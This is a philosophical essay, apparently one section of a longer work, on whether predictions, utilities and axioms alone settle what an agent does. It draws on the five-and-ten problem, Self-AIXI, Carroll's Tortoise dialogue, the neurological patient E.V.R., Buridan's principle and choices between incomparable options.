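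Telling the agent to write *a* wherever its own code appears would settle this case, but it doesn't cover a predictor that runs a different program with the same output. The agent could look for a proof that the two programs always agree, but it would be reasoning about its own code again. cousin_it raised a similar problem about checking proofs. An agent seems to need to know its own code to recognise that a statement is about its own action.

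A reader suggested to Slepnev running the world program with 1, 2, 3 and so on in place of the agent's act and keeping the best. This runs into the same difficulty. It works when it is obvious where the act enters the program, and the follow-up post *Controlling Constant Programs* deals with cases where it isn't. The world program there has no inputs, so its output looks like a fixed number, and the agent has to discover that the number depends on what it does.

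*Embedded Agency* argues more generally that once we can imagine plugging different agents into a problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". The critic is right that most practical programs never face the five-and-ten problem, but that is because their programmers have already made this division and, in doing so, chosen what to suppose.

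### Acting against proofs

Another way to block the spurious proof is to have the agent check, before it compares its options, whether it can prove that it won't take a particular option. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option at once. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a willingness to defy proofs about one's own act as a form of diagonalisation, which means building something that does the opposite of whatever a list or proof implies about it.

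Suppose the five-and-ten agent has this rule, and S has a proof. The agent can also prove from the world's code that it gets $10 if it takes the $10. By S, it would get nothing if it took the $10. Both can be true only if it doesn't take the $10, so it has a proof that it won't. It therefore takes the $10, and its axioms have proved something false. If the axioms are consistent, then, S has no proof. (The check has to cover slightly longer proofs than the later search does, because combining the two results takes a few extra steps.)

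A consistent agent never uses this rule, because the proofs that would trigger it don't exist. But the agent still needs the rule, because without it those proofs could exist. It is hard to see the rule as anything except part of a decision procedure, since it doesn't predict anything or depend on how good the outcomes are.

It also prevents the agent from proving what it will do until it has done it, much as Levi thought that a deliberating person assigns no probabilities to her options. People don't seem to need this protection. You can be sure that you will take the $10 and still consider the $5. You may conclude that you would have to be blind to take the $5, but you still know that taking it would leave you with less money. *Embedded Agency* takes this as a sign that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand.

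Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the problem. In one of the paper's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous, because it would be malfunctioning. If that is its only reason for going left, it has made a mistake like the five-and-ten agent's.

Epsilon-exploration is a closer counterpart to defying proofs. The agent takes each act with some small probability, at moments it can't predict. It can do this by taking a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. If it faces similar problems often enough, it learns what its other options lead to.

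What it learns can still be misleading. Suppose an interviewer who can read character perfectly is assessing a candidate for a security guard job. If she stole on a random impulse, she might go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But if she concluded that stealing pays and made it her policy, the interviewer would see that and turn her down.

### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

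Proof-searching agents are given their axioms rather than learning them. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to studying how an agent should use a model of the world separately from how it learns one. She says a type of model is meaningful only together with a way of learning models of that type. Like Demski, she points to repeated play of Newcomb's problem, where an ordinary learning program comes to model taking one box as the cause of the money. She would rather study that learning process than assume a model and ask what to do with it.

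Versions of AIXI that predict their own acts bring learning and self-prediction together. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, call theirs Self-AIXI. Ordinary AIXI plans by maximising at every future step. Self-AIXI maximises only over its present act, and predicts what it will do afterwards:

a_t = arg max_a Q(h, a)

Here h is the history so far, and Q(h, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as it predicts it will. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI predicts its own behavior using a weighted mixture of possible policies, with more weight on those that have predicted its actions accurately.

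So prediction replaces every maximisation except the one that chooses the agent's current action. Catt and colleagues claim to prove that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's and that it inherits AIXI's optimality properties. If this were true in general, predicting itself could give an agent nearly all the benefits of planning.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, proves that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI. The result applies to any agent of this type that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that. For any such number, there is a computable environment, and a choice of the universal machine that sets the agent's simplicity weights, for which the agent never comes to behave like one that plans ahead without limit.

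In a simplified example of how this could happen, an agent can stop each round and collect 2, or go on to a button that pays 10 if it presses it and nothing if it doesn't. If it went on, it would press the button, since 10 is better than nothing. But if it starts out believing there is only a 10% chance that it would, going on seems to be worth 1, so it stops. It never reaches the button, so it never learns that it was wrong about itself. Its case differs from that of Professor Procrastinate, who was right to turn down the review because his low opinion of himself was accurate.

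*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also reports that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions, as Cole Wyeth had pointed out in 2025. The paper avoids these assumptions by making Self-AIXI explore, which it does by occasionally acting at random. The agent's performance then provably comes close to the best possible in the long run. In the example, the agent would sometimes go on by chance and observe that it presses the button. Once it put the probability of pressing above 20%, it would go on deliberately.

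A separate question is whether an agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent. An agent that maximises on the basis of self-predictions may not be among the policies it considers, in which case it can't predict itself correctly. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best policies for agents that are uncertain which member of the class they face. They use the same machinery to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, answering a question Catt and colleagues had left open.

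The construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to go left than right, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random and the program goes left half the time. Randomness makes a fixed point possible here, as continuous functions do in FixDT.

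The same device handles the regress that arises when two players each try to predict the other. There may be more than one consistent set of predictions, and the oracle selects one that all the players share. No computer could run such an oracle exactly. A program could approximate its answers as closely as we like, but it could never compute how close the approximation was.

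## Why premises alone do not produce an act

Slepnev's proof-searching agent carries out the instruction to take the best proven result, rather than deducing its act from that instruction. According to an older argument, every reasoner must carry out some rule in this way, because premises alone don't produce a conclusion. If that is true of acting as well as believing, a complete set of predictions, utilities and axioms would not be enough to make the commuter pick up her umbrella.

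### The Tortoise and the notebook

The argument comes from a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books and also a logician, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's first proof:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
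- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. It goes like this:

1. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes it down with the others.
2. The Tortoise points out that someone could accept A, B and C but still not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
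3. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still not Z. Achilles protests that logic will now take him by the throat and force him. The Tortoise replies that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, and it goes into the notebook as E.

When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

Achilles goes wrong when he asks the Tortoise to accept C. C doesn't strengthen the argument, because A and B already entail Z. It might help someone who hadn't noticed the connection, but the Tortoise has already noticed it once he accepts C. He still has to infer Z, and another premise only gives him one more thing to infer it from.

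The rule he fails to use is modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". *Constructivism and particularism* distinguishes seeing that modus ponens is valid from reasoning with it. If knowing the rule were all that let us infer things, we would have "only premises and no way to do anything with them".

Nobody responded to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise* (Engel, 2004) describes several readings of it, including Gilbert Ryle's, on which being able to infer is knowing *how* to do something, and no amount of knowing *that* something is so can replace it.

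### Agreeing and staying put

Philosophers have since written practical versions of the dialogue. Suppose the commuter accepts that taking her umbrella has the best expected outcome, and that she should do whatever has the best expected outcome. Unlike the Tortoise, she concludes that she should take the umbrella, but she keeps standing by the door. When a friend suggests that she also accept "I should do what I should do", she agrees at once but still doesn't take the umbrella.

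Simon Blackburn's *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995) describes a Tortoise who can accept everything Achilles tells him about his reasons and still wait to see what he himself will do. Blackburn concludes that facts and reasoning can't complete a decision by themselves. Like David Hume, he thinks something else has to move us, such as a desire or a passion.

James Dreier (1997) considers someone who wants something and knows how to get it, but isn't moved to act. Giving her another desire, the desire to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help, because she would be no better at acting on that desire than on the first.

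Changing the commuter's utilities has the same problem, because a larger difference in utility won't move someone who doesn't respond to utilities at all. Suppose she comes to value acting on her top-ranked option, and this is worth another 1. The umbrella's lead over leaving it at home grows from 0.7 to 1.7. That would help if she were merely sluggish and acted only on leads of more than 1, but then she would already be responding to utilities.

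Peter Railton, who distinguished the two kinds of consequentialism, suggested in 1997 that giving some weight to one's own ends is part of being an agent. On this view, the commuter doesn't need an argument for acting on what she wants, because if she never acted on her wants, we would have little reason to say she had any.

### What a rock lacks

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, extends the lesson to every possible mind. He calls the missing ingredient a *dynamic*, meaning something that happens in a physical system rather than data it stores. To reach conclusions, a mind needs the dynamic of adding Y to its beliefs when they include X and "if X, then Y". A rock doesn't have this dynamic, so it would never reach a conclusion even if we could keep loading it with premises.

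A mind needs more than premises and inference to act. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks, and that if a toddler is on the tracks, pulling her off is fuzzle. If it can use modus ponens, it concludes that pulling her off is fuzzle. But it won't move unless it also has a process that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its actions.

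If a mind doesn't already send fuzzle acts to its action system, believing that sending them is fuzzle won't make it start. Neither will a proof that minds that send them are more fuzzle than minds that don't, unless the mind already replaces its own code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

One commenter tried to restart the regress by arguing that if the mind needs a dynamic for acting on "X is fuzzle", it also needs Dynamic 2 to run the first dynamic at the right moment, then Dynamic 3, and so on. The reply was that "dynamics don't say things; they do things". This seems right, since a stretched spring snaps back when you let go, without a second spring to start it.

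Another commenter objected that the line between persuading something and setting it in motion isn't sharp, since one could build a machine out of a rock. That is true, but the builder would be using tools to give the rock a dynamic.

In people, the dynamic for drawing conclusions doesn't always work. Another reader of the post said they sometimes take a long time to get from "A", "B" and "A and B imply C" to C. Their example was knowing that *aqua* is Latin for water but not connecting it with "aqueduct". They suggested that we often miss conclusions because we never think of the premises at the same time. So a reminder can sometimes get a person to draw the conclusion, although it is only another premise.

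### The argument in steps

The regress argument against the reduction thesis goes roughly as follows:

1. Predictions, valuations and axioms are all claims that an agent accepts.
2. An agent can accept any set of claims and still not act on it.
3. Adding another claim, even one about what to do with the rest, only gives a larger set of claims.
4. So no set of accepted claims is enough for an act.

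The second premise is easy to believe about a single morning but harder to believe about a whole life. If the commuter said every day that she should take the top-ranked option and never did, we might doubt that she meant it. Perhaps accepting "I should take the umbrella" partly consists in tending to take it. If so, the second premise is false, but accepting a claim is also more than storing it, because it includes a tendency to act that writing out the claim doesn't produce.

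The first premise also has a weakness, because valuing something may not be accepting a claim. Hunger, for example, isn't something one agrees with. If utilities measure the strength of desires, as realists think, then valuing an outcome may already include some motivation to get it, and the regress never starts. Blackburn could accept this. The argument therefore works best against views that treat desires as beliefs, such as the desire-as-belief thesis. If all the commuter's values are beliefs about what is good, none of them includes any motivation unless something adds it.

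The regress also applies to prediction. If the commuter believes that dark clouds bring rain and sees dark clouds, she still has to infer that it will rain. So a reductionist can fairly object that nobody ever thought of a predictor as just a set of sentences, since a predictor also has working machinery for drawing inferences. But that machinery produces only beliefs. Hieronymi's volunteer had inferred that she would go for a walk, and she still wasn't walking. She needed something to get her from that conclusion to moving her legs, which modus ponens doesn't do.

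### Is the missing link trivial?

The natural reply is that the agent does need a disposition to do whatever ranks highest, but that this disposition is trivial. Likewise, a computer's processor executes each instruction in a program, and nobody counts that execution as a further step of the program.

The reply is half right to treat both picking the option with the highest value and carrying it out as mere execution. Carrying out an option that has already been picked is hard to see as a further choice. Picking the option with the highest value is different, because a machine with the same predictions and values could pick a different one, as the minimising version of AIXI would. Whether granting both dispositions gives up the thesis depends on whether the thesis is about components, concepts or norms.

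An agent can decide without having a separate *component* for deciding. In a simple machine, for example, the value of each option could set the strength of a signal to the motors that would carry it out, and the strongest signal could block the rest. No part of this machine would be devoted solely to choosing, but its wiring would still contain a selection rule.

The claim about *concepts* is harder to defend. A friend who knows the commuter well might predict and value each of her options exactly as she does, but that wouldn't be choosing for her. So someone could understand predicting and valuing without understanding choosing, unless "valuing" already means valuing in a way that moves a person to act.

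"Fuzzle" is a word of that sort. Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether it meant "morally right" or something like "I choose". "I choose" seems closer, because all we know about fuzzle acts is that the mind sends them to its action system. One reader suggested that people start with the dynamic and only later name the kind of thing they already do. A reductionist can use "value" in the same way, but then the thesis about concepts is true by definition and doesn't explain how people choose.

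The claim about norms is the hardest to defend. A processor that skips an instruction is faulty, but it hasn't reasoned badly. We could say the same of the commuter when she leaves her umbrella behind against her own judgment. But calling this a fault requires a standard for what she should have done, and her disposition determines only what she does.

On a more sceptical reading of Carroll, which Engel connects with Wittgenstein, we have no principled reason to treat the step from A and B to Z as modus ponens instead of some deviant rule, "schmodus ponens". Suppose the commuter takes the top-ranked option every day except Tuesday. Her disposition could be to take the top-ranked option, with a lapse every Tuesday, or to take it except on Tuesdays, with no lapses. To count Tuesdays as mistakes, we need a standard for how she should select options as well as a description of how she does.

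### Matching intentions to abilities

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, give a more detailed account of how a representation could lead to an act. They argue against the view that nobody can act without thinking of herself *as* herself. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. They think it is enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot and believes that ducking would save François. He doesn't also need the thought "I am François".

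Some of a person's intentions lead to acts and others don't. In the *action inventory model*, every agent has an inventory of acts he can perform and constantly tries to match his intentions with it. He acts when he notices a match, and an intention with no match leads to no act. So if the commuter intends that she take the umbrella, she takes it, but if she intends that the rain stop, nothing happens.

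In the last step of this model, the match has to set off the act directly. If noticing the match only gave François another belief, "this intention matches something I can do," he could accept it and still not duck.

Cappelen and Dever call the model a "proof of concept" and don't claim that people work this way. They also offer several alternatives. In one, a demigod called Semiramis can make a beer appear on the table just by intending it, but can't make a biscuit appear on the sideboard. Electric shocks and rewards of ambrosia could train her to stop forming biscuit intentions. Her intentions would then fit her abilities because of the training, without her having beliefs about her limits or representing the fit in any other way.

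Cappelen and Dever also imagine an executive whose assistants monitor his brain and carry out his intentions. They see no reason why the work couldn't get done even if each assistant left it to another, and so on forever, though they admit that such cases are tricky. One may well doubt this. But even if they are right, the chain differs from Achilles's notebook, because every assistant responds to an intention by doing something about it, whereas a new line in the notebook produces no action.

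The model starts from intentions, so it doesn't explain how a ranking becomes an intention. If the commuter intended to take her umbrella and also intended to take her raincoat instead, both intentions would match her inventory. Something has to select an option before the matching begins.

### E.V.R. and the gambling task

Some neurological patients look at first like real-life versions of the practical Tortoise. The best known is E.V.R., a successful accountant until he suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down in the middle of the front of the brain. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that his intellect and memory were still above average afterwards, but that he divorced twice in two years, drifted between jobs and went bankrupt after joining a risky business venture.

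He also found small decisions very hard. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes a description of him trying to choose a restaurant. He would spend hours discussing each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drive to each to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, found that a man with this kind of damage could still list the options in a social situation and foresee their consequences when tested in the laboratory. Damasio adds in *Descartes' Error* that his patient's attention, language, calculation and abstract logic were intact too. The only other marked change was in the patient's ability to experience feelings, which Damasio took as a clue that feelings are part of the machinery of reason.

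To study such patients' decisions, Damasio and his colleagues designed a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the payoffs. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much money as they can:

| | Average win per card | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|
| Decks A and B | $100 | −$250 |
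| Decks C and D | $50 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A pay $1,000 but carry $1,250 in penalties. Drawing only from A and B would lose a player $2,500 over the whole game, more than the starting stake, while drawing only from C and D would gain them $2,500.

Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D. In the original 1994 study by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing badly even after repeated losses. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, the researchers proposed that these patients might be unusually sensitive to reward, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

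To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers reversed the game so that punishments came at once and rewards came later. Healthy players again learned to prefer the good decks, and the patients again preferred the bad ones. This favours the third explanation, because a patient who only cared too much about rewards, or too little about punishments, should have had no trouble choosing the decks whose large penalties led to even larger rewards.

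None of this isolates a missing link between judgment and action. In the gambling task, the patients draw cards without difficulty but choose badly. Insensitivity to the future, a failure to predict or value later results, would explain those choices. Performance on the task is also weak evidence about this part of the brain, as Messimeris and colleagues point out, because damage elsewhere can impair performance too, and because the game mixes certain results with probable ones and includes apparent reversals of which decks pay.

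The damage in these cases may instead impair valuation and leave selection intact. Many neuroscientists think the ventromedial area represents the values of very different goods on a common scale. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed group studies of patients with damage there and found only small and inconsistent effects on the coherence of their choices. In one set of results, the patients' preferences varied more from one occasion to the next but were still basically transitive. The patients also made decisions readily, which doesn't fit the idea that they had lost the ability to select an option.

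Unstable values could produce this pattern even if the selection rule always picks the option that scores highest at the time. Suppose the commuter's values of 7.7 and 7.0 each drift up or down by as much as half a point. On some mornings, leaving the umbrella scores 7.4 and taking it scores 7.3, so she leaves it.

Other findings suggest that the patients' problem is with valuation. They consistently have trouble when rewards switch from one stimulus to another. In one experiment, they kept choosing stimuli associated with a food after they had eaten their fill of it. They seem to enjoy winning money as much as other people do, so their problem is more likely to be with updating the value they expect than with feeling pleasure.

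The rival explanation could also explain E.V.R.'s trouble choosing a restaurant. If his values for the menu, the seating and the atmosphere never combined into a stable overall value for each restaurant, a rule that picks the highest value could not have worked reliably. Damasio's own theory is closer to this explanation than to one in which the selection rule is broken. He thinks feelings help us predict an uncertain future and guide us to the point where logic is useful, but he denies that they decide for us.

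A reductionist can therefore accept the clinical evidence as long as valuing means more than having correct opinions about consequences. E.V.R. seems to have had plenty of correct opinions about what his acts would lead to, but they did little to guide him. His case is awkward for anyone who thinks that values are beliefs.

Damage deeper in the brain may produce something closer to the practical Tortoise. Healthy people put more effort into a task when the reward is larger. Messimeris and colleagues measured this effect by the speed of eye movements. They report that ventromedial damage moderately weakens it, while damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, two structures below the cortex, abolishes it. The reward may no longer matter to these patients, or it may still matter but no longer affect how hard they try.

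## Ties, incomparable options and when to stop predicting

The practical Tortoise has a top-ranked option and doesn't take it. An agent can also finish predicting and valuing without a top-ranked option, because two options tie or because she can't compare them. Predicting also takes time and effort, so she has to stop at some point.

### Picking

If the chance of rain is exactly 2/9, taking the umbrella and leaving it at home both have an expected utility of about 7.8. The rule "take the highest" then selects both acts, but the commuter can perform only one. Learning more about how she feels about getting wet wouldn't help, because the table already includes that.

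In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use "picking" to mean taking one of several options without preferring it to the others. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, explains the contrast with a bowl of identical sweets. If choosing means choosing for a reason, and such a reason requires a preference, then someone who wants a sweet but has no preference among them can't choose one, though she can still take one. Leibniz also concluded that there is no choosing between things that are "absolutely indifferent".

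Picking is more common than it might seem from the sweets example. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, Pettigrew points out that people can also pick between options that differ, as long as the differences are unknown or don't affect the options' value. The choice can also be serious, since a doctor with one dose and two equally needy patients may face a tie. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four things people do when their reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging.

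A defender of the reduction thesis can add an axiom for ties, such as Hutter's dictionary-order convention. Shoppers use similar rules, such as always taking the left-hand can from a row of similar soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call adopting such a rule a second-order decision, a decision about how to make decisions.

The axiom settles the act, but it isn't a prediction and is hard to treat as a preference. Suppose we say that the shopper slightly prefers left-hand cans. She would still take the right-hand can for any discount, however small. Continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, now requires a gamble between a discounted right-hand can and a full-price right-hand can that is exactly as good to her as the left-hand can. No such gamble exists, because she prefers the gamble if it offers any chance of the discount and the left-hand can if it offers none. So no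 utility function can represent her bias, and it has to be part of her selection rule. Pettigrew reports that Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used biases like this against economists who identify preferences with patterns of choice, since the shopper always takes the left-hand can *because* she is indifferent.

The shopper has a reason to adopt some bias, because it saves her from dithering and may take less effort than tossing a coin. But she has no reason to favour the left over the right, so unless habit settles it, she has to pick her bias as well. In some other cases, values supply the extra axiom that breaks the tie. Courts acquit when the evidence is evenly balanced because people think it worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty, and because they don't want each judge to break ties differently.

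### Buridan's principle

A physical agent that has a rule for ties still has to detect them, and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that no such agent can be sure of doing this in time. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, starts from the old story of a donkey that starves because it stands midway between two bales of hay and has no reason to prefer either. His version goes like this:

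1. Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and start the donkey at a point x between them. Let A_t(x) be its position after t seconds.
2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.
3. The donkey obeys the laws of physics, so A_t(x) is a continuous function of x. If it starts from a slightly different place, it can't jump to a completely different position at time t.
4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So from some starting points, the donkey is still between the bales after t seconds.
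5. This is true for any t, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

Lamport's general principle is that nothing can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, first written in 1976) proves this more formally for electronic devices. A continuous device turns a connected range of inputs into a connected range of outputs, but the outputs that count as decided fall into separate groups. Some inputs must therefore lead to an output in between.

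Suppose the donkey's distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If it starts a quarter of the way along the line, it reaches a bale in one second. If it starts a thousandth of the line from the midpoint, it takes about 9 seconds, and from a millionth it takes about 19. If it starts exactly in the middle, it never arrives. After t seconds, the starting points from which it still hasn't reached a bale make up 2^(−t) of the line, which is about one part in a million after 20 seconds. So the donkey will almost certainly eat, but we can't name a time by which it must have started eating.

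The commuter is in a similar position if p, her probability of rain, can take any value. Taking the umbrella is worth 9p − 2 more than leaving it at home. If her movements depend continuously on that difference, for some values of p close to 2/9 she will still be hesitating when her bus leaves.

Commonly suggested defaults, such as "if you haven't decided after ten seconds, take the umbrella," still require the commuter to determine whether she has decided, and she may be halfway through reaching for the umbrella when the ten seconds are up. *Events of Low Probability*, a post about Lamport's argument, agrees with him that a default only moves the decision back a step. His proof assumes nothing about how the donkey decides, so it also covers a donkey with a default, which is another continuous mechanism.

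Noise doesn't help either. Random vibrations will knock a ball off a knife edge, so nobody could starve the donkey on purpose. But if we put the ball down at random, the vibrations are as likely to keep it on the edge as to push it off. The only ways to avoid the problem are to remove the decision or to make it less discrete. A driver who always waited at railway crossings would have no decision to make and would never hesitate in front of a train, but he would also wait when the next train was an hour away. Someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can make the choice less discrete by having half of each.

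Computer designers encountered the principle as the arbiter problem. When a device such as a keyboard needs attention, it raises a signal called an interrupt flag, which the computer checks before each instruction. A signal of 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", but if the computer checks while the voltage is changing, it may find 2.5 volts. Some circuits may then read "no" while others read "yes". It makes little difference whether the computer deals with the keyboard now or one instruction later, but all its circuits have to use the same answer. Lamport says that engineers overlooked the problem for years because they didn't believe their circuits could produce a signal halfway between "no" and "yes".

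They now usually give the circuit more time. The computer can decide whether to interrupt after the third instruction from now, rather than after the current one. The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, as it does for the donkey, so a short delay makes this failure much rarer than other kinds. The computer can also wait until the circuit decides, which is usually quick, but most computers run on a clock that starts each instruction on schedule.

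The principle depends on physics being continuous. Lamport argues that it still holds under quantum mechanics, though he admits he has no general proof. He also points out that no experiment could show that a decision might take forever. In practice, the principle means that a decision will occasionally take much longer than usual.

A reductionist can fairly reply that predictors have the same problem. Lamport suggests that recognising something as a chair or a table is a discrete decision based on a continuous pattern of light. But a forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a probability, which can move from 0.22 to 0.23 as the evidence changes, whereas the commuter has to either take the umbrella or leave it. No axiom can guarantee that a graded judgement becomes one act or another by a deadline, because the difficulty lies in whatever carries out the axioms. This still seems a weak objection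 to the reduction thesis if the thesis is a claim about standards, since a commuter who has a principle for choosing may still decide late through bad luck.

### Several options, each best under some probability

Even the smallest improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it leaves many hard choices unsettled. A single parent who can't decide between her present job and a dream job in another city probably still won't be able to decide if the new employer adds $50 to the salary. Her preferences seem incomplete, in that she neither ranks one job above the other nor considers them exactly equal.

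Beliefs can be incomplete in a similar way. Suppose the commuter has conflicting evidence about the weather and can say only that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. She also has a third option, a thin jacket that keeps out a little rain:

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility if rain is 0.1 | Expected utility if rain is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
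| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Wear the thin jacket | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Going without is best if the probability is below 2/9, and the umbrella is best if it is above. An extra 0.1 for going without would decide the choice if the two options were tied, but it doesn't here. Going without would need an extra 1.6 or more to beat the umbrella under every probability in the range.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

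- *E-admissibility*, proposed by Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the range.
- *Maximality* permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the range.

Maximality and E-admissibility both permit the umbrella and going without, but only maximality permits the jacket. The jacket beats the umbrella when the probability of rain is below 0.2, and it beats going without when the probability is above 0.25. Neither alternative beats it throughout the range, so maximality permits it. But no probability is both below 0.2 and above 0.25, so the jacket is never the best of the three, and E-admissibility rules it out.

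E-admissibility seems to be right about the jacket. If the commuter tossed a fair coin between the umbrella and going without, she could expect 3.5 in the rain and 9 in the dry, which is better than the jacket in the rain and as good in the dry. If tossing the coin is one of her options, maximality rules out the jacket as well. But neither rule can decide between the umbrella and going without. Levi suggested a further rule, which is to choose the remaining option with the least bad worst result. That is the umbrella, whose worst result is 7.

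The defender might say that the commuter just hasn't finished predicting. The completeness axiom requires her to rank her options, and she could do so by reducing the range to a single number. But the axiom doesn't specify the number, and reasonable methods give different ones. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 0.4 is 0.25, which favours the umbrella. Another standard method takes the geometric means of the probabilities of rain and of dry weather, then rescales them to sum to 1. This gives about 0.21, which favours going without. Facts about the weather don't give her a reason to prefer either method.

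Another reply, that the commuter's eventual act will show which probability she really used, relies on the same inference that fails for the soup cans. If she leaves the umbrella behind but would have kept hesitating even if offered an extra 0.1 to leave it, it is misleading to say she had a single probability all along.

A choice can also change the values by which a person judges it. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit discusses irreversible decisions that change a person's own beliefs and values, such as a gifted young person's choice between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a mathematician. Suppose that as a pianist she would rate the musical life at 10 and the mathematical life at 4, and as a mathematician the reverse. Even if she could predict both lives perfectly, each career would be best by the values it would give her. The defender can stipulate that only her present values count,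 which is a natural way to read "by the agent's own lights". But if her present values don't rank the careers, she still has no answer.

We could treat the future pianist and the future mathematician as two members of a committee, and treat each probability in the commuter's range as a member too. A committee can know everything its members believe and want and still need a voting rule to decide. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, remarks that authors since Plato have noticed formal analogies between individual and group decisions.

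### Creating a reason

Permitting several options can also leave someone with less than they could have had after a series of choices. Suppose a traveller can't rank a safari against a diving holiday, and an extra $50 for either wouldn't change that. On Monday she puts $50 in the envelope that holds the safari ticket. On Tuesday she may keep one of the two envelopes, and she keeps the one with the diving ticket. Each choice was permissible on its own, but she could have had both the diving holiday and the $50.

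In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues against the view that a choice is justified as long as it isn't worse than any alternative, which is close to maximality. She says that rational choice theorists often assume this view and that Joseph Raz gives its best philosophical defence. She thinks Raz mistakenly treats practical reason as if it were a more restricted domain such as the law.

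Chang herself thinks options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. When the reasons provided by the situation leave two options on a par, the agent can commit herself to one and so create a new reason for it. By committing to the diving holiday, the traveller can give herself most reason to go diving. In the summaries of her papers in *Selected Publications*, Chang contrasts this active view of rationality with what she calls the "Passivist View", on which being rational means responding to reasons we already have.

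If Chang is right, the reduction thesis is false for hard choices. The thesis requires values to be fixed before the agent chooses, but on her view choosing partly determines how much reason the agent has for each option.

One objection is that if a commitment can justify going diving, perhaps it could also justify something stupid or cruel. Chang can answer that commitments create reasons only where the given reasons have run out, so they can't outweigh a clear case against an option. It is harder to explain why the traveller commits to diving rather than to the safari. She has no reason to favour either commitment, because if she had one, her reasons wouldn't have run out. So her commitment seems to be an instance of picking, and she gains the reason for diving only after she has picked it.

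I think the objection works against the claim that the will makes hard choices fully reasoned, but commitment may still create reasons that picking a can of soup doesn't. If the traveller commits on Monday to diving, she has a reason to put the $50 with the diving ticket and to keep that envelope on Tuesday. The shopper has no such reason to keep her can and will happily swap it for the next one.

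The defender can again add an axiom, such as "stick to your first plan" or "take the option with the best worst case". Such axioms can yield a single act, but they are part of the selection rule, as in the example of the farmer's crops.

### Paying for another prediction

So far the agents have had their predictions for free. Suppose instead that someone is choosing between option X, which is worth 10, and option Y, which she estimates at 9. She could run a further simulation, which has a 0.2 probability of showing that Y is worth 13 and otherwise will show that it is worth 8. (Her estimate already reflects this, since 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.)

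Without the simulation, she takes X and gets 10. With it, she takes Y if it turns out to be worth 13, and X otherwise:

0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.6

The simulation's expected gain is therefore 0.6. It is worth running if it costs 0.5, and not if it costs 0.7.

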